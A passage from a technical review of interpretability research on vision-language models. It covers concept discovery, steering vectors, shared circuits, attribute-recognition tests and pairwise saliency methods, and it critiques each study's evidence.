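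Another control ran the whole procedure on images of random noise and scored even lower than random words. But a model is unlikely to output "dog" when given noise, so this control probably removes the word as well as the photo.

The results by layer are also ambiguous. In early layers, the concepts' words fitted the photos no better than random words did, and the fit improved noticeably around layers 20 to 25. Parekh and colleagues conclude that multimodal structure starts to appear there. But the same pattern would appear if the objection is correct, because the output matrix is designed to decode the last layer, and "dog" becomes easier to decode as the model gets closer to outputting it.

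Choosing "dog" as the target word guarantees that a concept will be linked to "dog", but not to "black" or "puppy". In a small test, Parekh and colleagues labelled 160 new "dog" photos by hand and checked which ones activated a concept to more than half its maximum. All the photos that strongly activated the hot-dog concept showed hot dogs. For the other three concepts, 93.3% of such photos showed black dogs, 76% showed brown or orange dogs, and 50% showed bulldogs, respectively. The bulldog concept also responded to toy dogs. This test is better evidence than the CLIPScores because the target word is the same for every photo. But it covered only four concepts, which the researchers already knew were in the dictionary, and it did not count the black dogs that the black-dog concept missed.

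Even "black" may come from the caption rather than directly from the picture. If the caption so far reads "a black", the vector at the next position also contains that word.

It would be fairer to compare each concept's words with those of the other "dog" concepts instead of random words. If photos for the black-dog concept match that concept's words better than they match the puppy concept's words, the target word "dog" cannot be the reason. Giving the model the same opening for every photo, such as "a picture of a", would also rule out the influence of earlier words in the caption.

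CoX-LMM's concepts connect what is in a photo to words the model can produce. They may well be shared concepts, but showing this would require testing whether text about a black dog, without a photo, activates the same direction. They are not evidence of joint concepts, since a dog's colour is visible in the photo alone.

### How fine-tuning moves the concepts

Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) used the same approach in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* to study how further training changes a model's concepts. They fine-tuned LLaVA separately on descriptions that emphasised places, colours or sentiments. They used k-means to find 20 concepts for a word before and after each fine-tuning, then compared the words decoded from each original concept with those decoded from the most similar new concept.

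Some concepts only became more specialised, while others changed almost completely. After fine-tuning on places, for example, concepts for "bus" gained words such as "district" and "crossing".

They then tried to reconstruct the new concepts from the old ones. For each original concept, they took the photos that activated it most, averaged the changes fine-tuning had made to those photos' vectors, and added the average to the concept. Most of the shifted concepts shared more words with the fine-tuned concepts than the originals did, but the reconstruction was only partial.

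A k-means concept is the average of its photos' original vectors, *a*. Adding the average shift, *b* − *a*, gives the average of the same photos' fine-tuned vectors, *b*. The method therefore tests whether photos that formed a group before fine-tuning still belong together afterwards. It cannot predict the new concepts without the fine-tuned model, which is needed to compute the shifts. Partial recovery suggests that fine-tuning moved many groups more or less intact and broke up others. Consistent with this, recovery after the colour fine-tuning was better for concepts whose photos had moved in similar directions (a correlation of 0.65).

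### Steering answers with differences between vectors

Khayatan and colleagues also changed LLaVA's answers to questions about pictures by adding a vector to its internal features. This vector was not one of the fine-tuning shifts. To turn "yes" into "no", they subtracted the average vector for "yes" answers from the average for "no" answers and added the difference at the last layer:

| Steering | Change in original answer | Change in target answer | Accuracy on that type of question |
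|---|---|---|---|
| Yes → no | −828 | +828 | 90.8% → 69.0% |
| 1 → 3 | −215 | +144 | 58.5% → 54.5% |
| White → black | −98 | +441 | 71.1% → 58.4% |

Accuracy on other question types fell by about two points at most. The steering was less precise within a question type. "Black" answers rose by 441 while "white" answers fell by only 98, so at least 343 of the new "black" answers replaced something other than "white".

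Steering towards a whole type of answer had mixed results. It increased yes/no answers from 366 to 557 and numerical answers from 122 to 201, but all other answers only from 494 to 501.

These results are weak evidence about concepts that combine image and text, because the steering takes place at the last layer. If *h* is the last-layer vector, *s* the steering vector and *W* the output matrix, then *W*(*h* + *s*) = *Wh* + *Ws*. Apart from normalisation, steering therefore changes each word's score by an amount that is the same for every picture and question. Raising the score of "no" by a fixed amount would be enough to turn many "yes" answers into "no", whether or not the model has any concept of negation.

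A safety experiment by Khayatan and colleagues is more relevant to shared concepts. They presented the same harmful requests either as text alone or as text with an image, and computed a steering vector from the model's responses to the two forms. Adding this vector to Qwen2-VL reduced the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse from 45% to 5%. This may mean that the model represented a harmful request somewhat differently when part of it came as an image, but the vector could also contain any other difference between the two formats.

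### Whether image and text use the same components

Images and text can share a concept even if the model computes it differently for each. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three models five tasks, each with an image version and a text version. One task was to count the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. For each version of a task, they looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of neurons and attention heads (the parts that move information between positions) that reproduces at least 80% of the model's performance.

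The image and text circuits had only 18% of their components in common on average, after a correction for chance. The overlap depended on the part of the prompt:

- At the positions of the picture or list itself, it was close to zero.
- At the question, it was 12%, although the question had the same words in both versions.
- At the final position, where the model produces its answer, it was 38%.

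Nikankin and colleagues then swapped components between the text and image circuits. Swapping the question components or the answer components, in either direction, hardly affected performance. But swapping the components that process the picture or list reduced performance to the level obtained with random components.

Different components can therefore do much the same job once the model has taken in the picture or list. The low overlap may exaggerate how separate the image and text circuits are, because if several components can do the same job, a search for the smallest sufficient circuit may pick one in the image version and another in the text version. The fact that components can do each other's job is evidence for shared processing at the question and answer stages, but the circuits do not isolate a nameable concept, either one shared by image and text or one formed by combining them.

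The vectors at the image positions became more similar to those for the matching text in deeper layers, but by then most of the needed information had already reached the question's positions. Nikankin and colleagues copied the late image vectors back into earlier layers and ran the model again. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about 32% of the gap between image and text. The same procedure gave a smaller gain on text prompts in roughly 79% of cases, so extra computation alone probably does not explain the improvement.

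*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) reports earlier alignment than Nikankin and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible. The method starts from a word, such as "Jupiter", and adjusts the pixels of an image until its internal vector aligns with the word's vector at a chosen layer. Even at layer 1, the resulting images look like the thing named. This shows that *some* picture of Jupiter lines up with the word early on, whereas Nikankin and colleagues measured how closely the task images lined up with their text versions. Early layers may contain a weak common direction that later layers strengthen.

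### Searching image and text positions together

CoX-LMM examines one word at a time. Two studies from 2026 instead divided up all the activations of a fused model, from both image patches and words.

Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, grouped activations into 8,192 neighbourhoods per layer. Each neighbourhood has a centre and ten directions along which its members vary, so it resembles a k-means cluster with a shape of its own. They called a neighbourhood mixed if neither images nor text supplied 80% or more of its members:

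| Model | Mixed, early layer | Mixed, middle layer | Mixed, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 | 55 | 472 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 464 | 61 | 128 |

The different patterns fit the models' designs, since LLaVA receives image features only at its input, while Qwen3-VL also adds them in several early layers. In both models, fewer than 6% of neighbourhoods were mixed at every layer tested, so image and text activations remained largely separate even inside fused models.

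The examples of mixed neighbourhoods look like shared concepts. One in LLaVA contained pictures of rockets and text about space launches, and one in Qwen3-VL was about polar bears. But checking whether a neighbourhood is mixed does not test for joint concepts. If the caption follows the image, an irony feature can appear only at text positions, so its neighbourhood would probably be classed as text rather than mixed.

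In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on image patches and words from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with one dictionary for both. The ordinary version learned less consistent features for images than for text. A feature for a park bench, for example, might also fire on the grass. Features at layer 15 averaged 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text on a measure of how similar the inputs that activate a feature are to one another.

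Liao and colleagues then grouped neighbouring patches that the model treats alike, and rewarded features for covering one whole group and no others. At layer 15, the overlap between a feature's patches and a coherent image region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. The effect on sharing between image and text was modest. At layer 5, the proportion of features with matching image and text explanations, as judged by a language model, rose by 4.3%. Like the name-matching test in the first section, this measure would tend to miss a joint concept.

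### The same eye in prose, drawings and code

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports features in the company's Claude models that respond to the same concept in written descriptions and in pictures made from text or code. One sparse-autoencoder feature fired on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the eyes of an ASCII art face (drawn with keyboard characters), and on the circles representing eyes in SVG, a code for drawing pictures. The researchers had removed any labels identifying the parts of the face.

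Changing such features also changed what the model drew. Turning down a feature associated with saying "smile" produced frowning faces in ASCII and SVG, and turning up one for "cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. Anthropic presents this as preliminary work, like something discussed for a few minutes at a lab meeting.

All of these inputs are text. The eye feature connects different ways of writing an eye, but the experiments did not test whether it also fires on a photograph.

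The feature does depend on context, as a joint concept would have to. The character "@" did not activate it on its own, but did when it followed a few lines that suggested the outline of a head. An SVG circle counted as an eye only if the code for a face or body came before it. The feature thus responds to the two parts together rather than to either one alone, although both are in the same modality.

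### What isolating a joint concept would take

None of these studies isolated a concept that combines image and text. Most varied the picture or presented the same content as image and as text. To find a feature for irony, researchers would have to change the caption while keeping the photo fixed, and vice versa.

The additivity test for a model's output also works for a single feature. Researchers could place the photo before the caption and record the feature's value, *f*, at the caption's last word for all four combinations:

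*f*(storm, "lovely") − *f*(storm, "awful") − *f*(beach, "lovely") + *f*(beach, "awful")

The result is zero if the feature only adds something from the photo to something from the caption.

A large value would show that the feature depends on the combination, but not that it represents irony. Suppose a feature adds 2 for a storm photo and 2 for a caption that praises the weather, subtracts 3, and sets negative results to zero. It has a value of 1 for the ironic post and 0 for the other three, so it passes the test, yet it may detect only praise for the weather paired with a storm photo. Researchers would need to check whether it also responds to a photo of a burnt dinner captioned "delicious" and stays low for unrelated photos and captions.

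## Whether models recognise the attributes that people name

Concept discovery starts from a model's features and looks for names for them. Researchers can also start from a name, such as "red wing", and have the model score how well it fits a photo. CLIP can do this without further training, using its similarity score. Starting from a name removes the need to guess what a direction stands for, but a high score for "red wing" may still come from something else in the photo or the text. A red wing is visible in the photo alone, so these tests concern shared concepts, not joint ones.

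### Classification by description

CLIP normally classifies a photo by comparing it with class names, such as "hen" and "tiger", and choosing the closest. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, added descriptions. They asked the language model GPT-3 which visual features distinguish each class, then scored class *c* for photo *x* by averaging over its list of descriptions *D*(*c*):

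*s*(*c*, *x*) = (1/|*D*(*c*)|) × Σ φ(*d*, *x*), summed over every description *d* in *D*(*c*)

Here φ is CLIP's similarity between the photo and the description. With one of the larger CLIP models, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 75.0% on ImageNet, a set of photos in 1,000 classes, and from 41.5% to 48.7% on satellite images. On CUB, a set of 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, it rose only from 63.1% to 63.5%.

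Menon and Vondrick also argued that the method's scores explain its decisions. If a photo gets the label "tiger", a reader can check whether "stripes" had a high score. GPT-3 wrote its lists without seeing any photos, so they were sometimes poor. For "Vespa", which in ImageNet means the scooter, it described a wasp.

The texts given to CLIP still contained the class name, as in "hen, which has a beak". Menon and Vondrick included it because many descriptions are relative. A mouse's "long tail", for example, is shorter than an elephant's "short tail". But with the name included, a high score for "hen, which has a beak" could come entirely from the word "hen".

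### The true-attribute intervention test

Yun and colleagues tested attributes more strictly. They had a model score each bird photo against a fixed list of attributes and trained a linear classifier to predict the bird's class from those scores. Then they gave the classifier the bird's true attributes instead, marked 1 for present and 0 for absent. A classifier that has learned which attributes belong to which class should still predict the right one.

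The example below is adapted from one of theirs, with invented numbers. The model gives the blackbird a high score for "green plumage" because of the reeds behind it, and gives the hummingbird a low one because the light is poor:

| | "red wing" | "green plumage" |
|---|---|---|
| Red-winged blackbird, model's scores | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Green hummingbird, model's scores | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Red-winged blackbird, true attributes | 1 | 0 |
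| Green hummingbird, true attributes | 0 | 1 |

Only the "green plumage" score distinguishes the two photos, so the classifier learns to predict "blackbird" when that score is above about 0.55. It classifies both photos correctly using the scores, but gets both birds wrong when given the true attributes instead.

Yun and colleagues used two datasets. CUB has 312 expert-defined attributes, such as wing colour and bill shape. MIT-States has 53,000 photos labelled with pairs such as "ripe apple", and some test pairs never occur in training. Raising accuracy on new pairs can lower accuracy on familiar ones, so the score for MIT-States is the area under the curve of that trade-off (AUC). The gap in the table compares two classifiers, both tested on true attributes. It is the result of the classifier trained on true attributes (99.9 on MIT-States and 98.0 on CUB) minus the result of the one trained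 on the model's scores. A smaller gap is better.

| | MIT-States AUC, model's scores | MIT-States AUC, true attributes | Gap | CUB accuracy, model's scores | CUB accuracy, true attributes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 6.9 | 30.0 | 69.9 | 52.6 | 8.0 | 90.0 |
| ViLT | 3.8 | 4.1 | 95.8 | 40.1 | 9.2 | 88.8 |
| ALBEF | 5.8 | 37.9 | 62.0 | 44.6 | 7.6 | 90.4 |

On CUB, a classifier trained on all the available data used CLIP's attribute scores to identify the species in about half of the photos, but it was right only 8% of the time when it received the correct attributes instead.

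Part of that drop may come from the test itself. Suppose a model scores "red wing" at 25 for every bird that has red wings and at 20 for every other bird. These scores separate the two groups perfectly, and a classifier trained on them will put its threshold near 22.5. When the true values, 1 and 0, replace the scores, both fall below the threshold, so the classifier will treat every bird as if it had no red wings. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes well-calibrated scores.

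They also looked at the classifier's weights, which are less exposed to this problem. When the classifier learned from CLIP's scores, only 37.6% of the attributes with the largest weights for a species belonged to that species, compared with 96.5% when it learned from true attributes. The small size of some body parts did not seem to be the cause, since the figure was higher for the colour of the nape (56.4%) than for the colour of the larger wing (41.7%). On MIT-States, the classifier got 68.5% of objects (such as "apple") right but only 34.3% of attributes (such as "ripe").

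The "true" attributes in CUB do not always match what a photo shows. The annotations were inconsistent, so Yun and colleagues took a majority vote and gave every bird of a species the same attributes. If a species has a white belly, a photo that hides the belly is still labelled as showing one.

### Why the comparison does not isolate fusion

The table can't isolate the effect of fusion. CLIP has no fusion layers, ViLT fuses early and ALBEF fuses late, but the three models also learned from different data with different training objectives. CLIP learned only to match images with texts, while ViLT and ALBEF also learned to fill in missing words. The models also process images differently; for example, ALBEF's image encoder uses smaller patches than CLIP's. Their scores are different quantities too, since CLIP's is a dot product and the other two models' scores are the output of a component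 trained to judge whether an image and a text match.

Fusion doesn't explain the pattern of results. The two fused models have the largest and the smallest gaps on MIT-States. On CUB, all three gaps are within two points of each other because all three classifiers did badly. Yun and colleagues note that accuracy with the models' own scores rises with the amount of training data, and is highest for CLIP and lowest for ViLT.

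A proper test would compare the same encoders trained on the same data with and without fusion layers. ALBEF allows a simpler test, because its separate encoders already produce a similarity score before the fusion layers. Running the intervention test on the scores from before and after fusion would at least hold the data and the encoders constant.

### Good classification from meaningless attributes

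Even if a classifier can recognise birds using only attribute scores, the scores may not measure the attributes. Yun and colleagues tested this on MIT-States by replacing CLIP's attribute scores with random weighted sums of the numbers in its image vector. The AUC fell only from 6.9 to 6.2. Using the image vector directly gave an AUC of 7.0.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain why this happens. Let *a* be an image vector and *P* a matrix with one row per attribute, so that the attribute scores are *c* = *Pa*. Suppose all image vectors lie in a subspace of *m* dimensions, with a basis given by the columns of *U*. If there are at least *m* rows in *P*, even random ones will almost always allow the image vector to be recovered exactly:

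*a* = *U*(*PU*)⁺*c*

where (*PU*)⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the matrix that undoes *PU*. A linear classifier on the scores can therefore do whatever a linear classifier on the original vector could do, and the names of the attributes play no part in it.

They then reversed Yun and colleagues' test. Instead of feeding true attributes into a learned rule, they fed predicted attributes into the correct rule. Their images showed single objects with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square, in 36 classes. A small component learned to predict these attributes from labels that came from various sources:

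| Source of the attribute labels | Attribute accuracy | Class accuracy, learned rule | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

With CLIP's labels, the system classified 99% of the objects correctly but only 56% of the attributes. Grounding DINO scored 0.85, although it often failed to detect attributes that were present. Most attributes are absent from any given image, so a system that usually answers "absent" will usually be right.

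Random errors did little harm because they cancel out during training, but CLIP's errors were tied to particular image features, as when a model reports a boat wherever there is water, so training reproduced them. The images were plain geometric shapes on white backgrounds, unlike the photos CLIP learned from, and its attribute labels may well be better for photos. Even so, high class accuracy does not show that a model has the attributes right. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared several such systems on three datasets and also found that accuracy and attribute quality were not strongly correlated.

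### Class names as shortcuts

Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts*, tried to explain why Menon and Vondrick's results looked so much better than those of Yun and colleagues. They first varied the text that accompanies the class name:

| Text given to CLIP | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 71.6 | 63.1 |
| Class name and its descriptions | 75.0 | 63.5 |
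| Class name and randomly shuffled descriptions | 70.1 | 62.1 |
| Descriptions only | 22.1 | 5.3 |

Most of the accuracy comes from the name. A gull photo may match "California gull, which has yellow legs" because of the species name alone. If so, the match is not evidence that CLIP recognised the legs.

The descriptions help somewhat in this table. On ImageNet, the right ones did 4.9 points better than shuffled ones, which did slightly worse than no description. But Roth, Kim and colleagues had already found in *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) that meaningless additions can help as much as real descriptions. They added random words or strings of characters to the class names, giving texts such as "a photo of a waffle, which has jmhj, !J#m". Average accuracy over eight datasets was 57.3% with plain names, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% with random text.

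Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging several differently worded texts, which makes the vector for a class more reliable whatever the extra words mean. This fits Zang and colleagues' result if shuffled descriptions also do some harm, because they can point towards the wrong class, which random characters usually don't do.

Some of the original gain also depended on the baseline. Menon and Vondrick reported a 4.5-point improvement on ImageNet over using the class name alone, for the smallest CLIP model they tested. When Roth and colleagues used the standard wording "a photo of a…" for both methods, the improvement shrank to 1.1 points.

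Even when the text leaves out the class name, CLIP's score for a body part may reflect the class in the photo rather than the part itself. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP's scores for parts, such as a bird's tail, on photos with and without the part visible. On CUB, the average score was 15.58 when the part was visible, 15.61 when it was missing from a photo of the same class, and 12.73 for a different class that lacks the part. Within a class, photos without the part had the higher average in half of the comparisons on CUB, as expected by chance, and in 40% on ImageNet.

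CLIP therefore seems to score "tail" by whether the photo shows the kind of thing that has a tail. The experiment tested parts, not colours or patterns, so CLIP may still detect a red wing. However, the result means that a high score for "red wing" on a photo of a typical red-winged bird is weak evidence that it does.

### Selecting attributes the model can recognise

Zang and colleagues also thought that Yun and colleagues' test had been unfair to the models. Bird experts wrote the attributes, and a phrase like "crested head pattern" may be rare in the captions from which CLIP learned. (Yun and colleagues had tried seven sentence templates on MIT-States and still found large gaps, but a template does not change the attribute's name.) So Zang and colleagues looked for attributes that CLIP could recognise:

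1. Take the objects mentioned in a collection of three million captioned images, and ask a language model for visual features that distinguish each one.
2. For each proposed attribute, record *X*, CLIP's similarity between the attribute and an image, and *Y*, whether the language model considers the attribute relevant to the object in the caption.
3. Keep the attributes for which *X* and *Y* have high mutual information, meaning that knowing one tells us a lot about the other.

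"White belly" scores well because CLIP's similarity tends to be high for the birds that should have one, while "fish-eating" scores badly because it is true of many birds but hard to see. Mutual information does not capture the direction of a relationship, so an attribute that CLIP reliably scored *lower* on the birds that have it would also pass the filter.

Finally, Zang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's last layer. They used the language model's table of which classes have which attributes, and adjusted the attribute scores until the scores led to the class labels CLIP itself had predicted.

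They compared the selected attributes with ones that a language model had proposed and that they picked at random. On CUB the difference was large:

| | Language model alone | Selected attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy | 68.5 | 83.4 |
| Interpretability | 3.6 | 44.6 |
| Precision | 24.2 | 67.3 |
| Thoroughness | 27.0 | 71.0 |

Interpretability is the classifier's accuracy when it receives the reference attributes, as in Yun and colleagues' test, so higher is better here. Precision is the share of the classifier's most important attributes that people judged to describe the photo, and thoroughness is the share of the visible, relevant attributes that the classifier included. Three raters judged 100 photos for each dataset, and pairs of raters agreed 69.4% of the time on average. Zang and colleagues concluded that pretrained models do learn visual concepts.

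That conclusion is reasonable if it means that CLIP has learned *some* attributes. But it doesn't show whether CLIP recognises the attributes a person would choose, because the selection removed those on which CLIP did badly. For the same reason, a score on the selected attributes can't be compared with one on the full set. Yun and colleagues used all 312 attributes.

The reference answers are also a problem because the "Interpretability" score compares the classifier with what the language model associates with each class, not with what is in the photos. The same table of associations guided the fine-tuning, so a higher score afterwards is partly a result of training on the answers. On CUB, the selected attributes scored 25.5 before fine-tuning and 44.6 after it, so nearly half of the advantage over the language model alone depends on this step.

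The human ratings don't rely on the language model in the same way, but fine-tuning affected them too. On ImageNet, precision rose from 44.0 to 65.7 after fine-tuning. The first figure is the relevant one for a claim about what *pretrained* models learn, and it means that people rejected more than half of the attributes that mattered most to the classifier.

Even high precision would not rule out the shortcut that Kazmierczak and colleagues found. The raters saw only photos that the system had classified correctly. If CLIP recognises a penguin and associates penguins with white bellies, it will give "white belly" a high score and the raters will agree that the description fits, whether or not the belly affected the score.

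In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested part of this argument with a cleaner comparison, using an older, smaller version of CLIP. When they removed the class names from the text and kept GPT-3's descriptions, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.5% to 15.5%. Choosing five attributes per class from the same pool by their fit to training photos, also without class names, gave 19.4%. A larger pool raised this to 23.8%, and removing the limit of five raised it to 45.5%.

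The rise from 15.5% to 19.4% supports Zang and colleagues' point that the choice of attributes matters, since the pool and the model stayed the same. The 45.5% is harder to interpret because labelled photos determined which attributes went with each class, so an attribute could be chosen for separating the classes even if it didn't describe them. An equally large pool of random words would be a useful baseline, given how well random attributes did in Schmalwasser and colleagues' tests.

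### Attribute tests of newer models

Models built on language models can answer a direct question, such as "What is the wing colour of the bird?" Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, asked such questions about CUB photos, with a list of possible answers for each. The average accuracy in per cent was:

| | Colour | Pattern | Shape | Bill length | Size |
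|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 40.4 | 45.1 | 29.3 | 63.2 | 52.6 |
| InternVL3 | 47.4 | 50.1 | 31.0 | 71.0 | 52.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 47.2 | 56.1 | 48.8 | 71.8 | 52.7 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 61.2 | 65.0 | 47.2 | 86.0 | 55.9 |

(The lists of answers differ in length, so the columns are not comparable with each other.)

Between the two Gemini models, accuracy rose by 14 points for colour and for bill length and by nine for pattern, but fell slightly for shape. Yu and colleagues describe recent gains in colour as comparatively limited, which fits the open models better than it fits Gemini. Awkward wording is probably not the main reason for the errors, since InternVL3's accuracy on colour only went from 47.40% to 47.45% when Yu and colleagues rewrote the questions in ten different ways.

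Some of the model's apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. Yun and colleagues found these same annotations inconsistent enough to need a majority vote. Without a human score on the same questions, it is hard to say how far 61% is from the best achievable result. Gemini-3.5-flash is also a fast, inexpensive model, so stronger ones may do better.

A correct answer to one of these questions could still come from knowing the species. A model that recognises a red-winged blackbird can report a red wing from memory. Two recent benchmarks avoid this by keeping the object the same while the attribute changes:

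- *Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models* (2025) used computer-generated images of 67 kinds of everyday object in different colours, sizes and textures. Models trained on web data, such as CLIP and SigLIP, were good at matching colour words to the images, though their image features distinguished sizes less well.
- *FewMMBench* (2026) controlled for the object in questions about colour, material, texture and shape, and found them moderately hard for current models. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help.

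The colour result is probably the best evidence that these models recognise at least some attributes from the image itself, because the object's name gives no clue to its colour. But the result is for the colour of a whole object, which is much easier to recognise than the colour of a bird's nape.

Attributes seem less dependable when models produce them without a list to choose from. *Visual Input and Its Framing Affect Undermine the Stability of Attribute-based Descriptions* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, on several versions of the same picture. It kept only pictures whose subject every model recognised in every version. For some subjects, the way the picture was presented still changed the attributes the models gave.

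The evidence so far supports both Yun and colleagues' claim that a model can identify a bird without getting its attributes right and Zang and colleagues' claim that such a model may still have learned some attributes. It does not yet show how many of the detailed attributes in a set like CUB a current model detects in the photo and how many it infers from the species. Editing the photos could separate the two. A model that still reports a red wing after someone has recoloured a red-winged blackbird's wing blue is inferring the colour from the species.

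## What saliency maps show about a concept

A saliency map for "red wing" can highlight the wing even if the model has not detected the wing's colour, so it cannot replace editing photos as a test, though it may seem quicker. Some maps depend so little on the model that they are poor evidence even of which part of the image the model used.

### How researchers compute a map

The simplest maps use gradients. A gradient is the slope of the output with respect to one input number, such as a pixel's brightness. A steep slope means that a small change in brightness would change the output a lot.

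Gradients can understate a pixel's contribution when the output has levelled off. Suppose a score equals a pixel's value up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At a value of 3 the slope is zero, although setting the pixel to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a path from a blank input to the real one, then multiplies by the change in the pixel's value. Here the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the pixel gets 1/3 × 3 = 1, its full contribution.

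Masking methods hide part of the input and record how much the output changes. Other maps use a transformer's attention weights, the proportions in which a layer mixes the vectors from different positions. *Saliency-R1* (2026) compares its own maps for Qwen2.5-VL-3B with those of six other methods, two of which use attention alone. On captioned photos, removing the pixels ranked highest by its maps reduced the likelihood of the model's original response more than removing those ranked highest by any of the other methods.

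Researchers make a saliency map for a concept by explaining the concept's activation instead of the model's output. If the concept is a direction *v* in a layer's features *h*(*x*), its activation is *c*(*x*) = *v*·*h*(*x*), a single number, so gradient and masking methods work on it. An option that takes less computation is to compute *v*·*h* at each position in the layer and lay the resulting grid over the image. Attention weights are less suitable because each weight applies to the whole vector at a position, so they cannot separate two concepts there.

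### Where, but not what

A saliency map gives one number for each location in an image but doesn't describe the content there. If a feature activates on certain portraits and every map highlights the mouth, the feature might represent "smile" or "white teeth", since both fit the maps.

The usual tests of a saliency map do not help decide whether a concept should be called "smile" or "teeth". In a deletion test, researchers remove the most highlighted pixels first and measure how quickly the model's output falls. In an insertion test, they add those pixels first to a blank image and measure how quickly the output rises. Blanking out the mouth removes both the smile and the teeth, so a map can score perfectly on both tests whichever name is right.

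A map that highlights an unexpected place is ambiguous too. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, applied five saliency methods to 11 image classifiers. The classifiers detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays fairly well (AUC between 0.77 and 0.87), but only 0.9% to 3.3% of the pixels highlighted most strongly lay inside the region that experts had marked. That region covered 1.4% of the average image, so the maps did little better than chance. The classifiers may have relied on signs elsewhere in the X-ray, as Cedro and Chlebus suggest, or the maps may have been wrong.

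### Why separate image and text maps hide interactions

For a photo with a caption, researchers often make one map of the image and another of the text. Imagine a photo of a dog and a ball, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ measure how strongly the dog and the ball appear, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ do the same for the words "dog" and "ball". One model matches each word with the right object, and another swaps them:

- Correct model: *f* = *x*₁*t*₁ + *x*₂*t*₂
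- Confused model: *f* = *x*₁*t*₂ + *x*₂*t*₁

If all four values are 1, both models have a score of 2, and the gradient with respect to every value is 1. The two models therefore have identical image maps and identical text maps, even though one of them confuses the dog with the ball.

To tell them apart, we need a score for each pair of an image part and a word. Take *f* = *x*·*t* + *x*, in which the first term depends on the combination and the second on the image alone. The slope with respect to *x* is *t* + 1, which mixes the two terms. Taking the slope of that result with respect to *t* leaves 1, which comes entirely from the first term, because the second does not change with *t*. This is the mixed second derivative:

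∂²*f*/∂*x*∂*t* = 1

It is always zero for an additive model. In the dog example, it is 1 for the dog and the word "dog" in the correct model and 0 in the confused one.

InterSHAP isolates the same term without derivatives. It takes the output with both inputs, subtracts the output with each input alone, and adds the output with neither. With *x* = 2, *t* = 3 and zeros for missing inputs, this gives 8 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 6, which equals *x*·*t*.

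### Pairwise maps for CLIP

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, worked out how to divide this difference among all pairs of image patches and words. CLIP's score is a sum of products *g*ₖ*h*ₖ, where *g* is the image vector and *h* the text vector. Because neither encoder receives the other's input, the mixed derivative for image value *i* and text value *j* is simply

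Σₖ (∂*g*ₖ/∂*x*ᵢ)(∂*h*ₖ/∂*y*ⱼ)

Like integrated gradients, the method averages each encoder's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The pair scores add up to the four-term difference, apart from a small numerical error. They add up to CLIP's similarity score only if pairs with a blank image or blank text score close to zero. The method also requires separate encoders, so it does not work on fused models such as LLaVA.

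Moeller and colleagues tested the method by selecting a word in a caption, such as "clock", and checking whether the highest-scoring patch lay inside a box people had drawn around the object. For OpenAI's CLIP on COCO photos, it did in 79.0% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the best of the other pairwise methods. In a deletion test on the image, those other methods did about the same as removing patches at random, or worse.

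The scores suggest that mismatches also lower CLIP's rating of a caption. In photos with two different objects, a word's score was positive with its own object in 97.1% of cases and negative with the other object in 65.6%. But the matching was uneven across objects. In a version of CLIP trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned images, an average of 92% of the positive scores for "sheep" fell inside the box around the sheep, compared with 7% for "snowboard". Box size may explain part of that difference, since a larger box covers more of any map. About half of the clear failures involved objects that usually appear together, such as those in bathrooms or on baseball fields.

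Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, introduced FIxLIP, which uses masking instead of gradients. It hides random subsets of patches and words and records CLIP's similarity for each. It then looks for numbers *e* that predict the similarity from the parts left visible:

similarity ≈ *e*₀ + Σ *e*ᵢ + Σ *e*ᵢⱼ

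The first sum covers single parts and the second covers pairs, including pairs within the image or within the text. If *x* and *t* can only be 0 or 1, fitting *x*·*t* + *x* this way gives a coefficient of 1 for the pair and 1 for *x* alone, so FIxLIP keeps the image-only term that the mixed derivative removes. For an image of 196 patches and a text of 30 tokens, the fit has 25,425 unknowns for the pairs alone.

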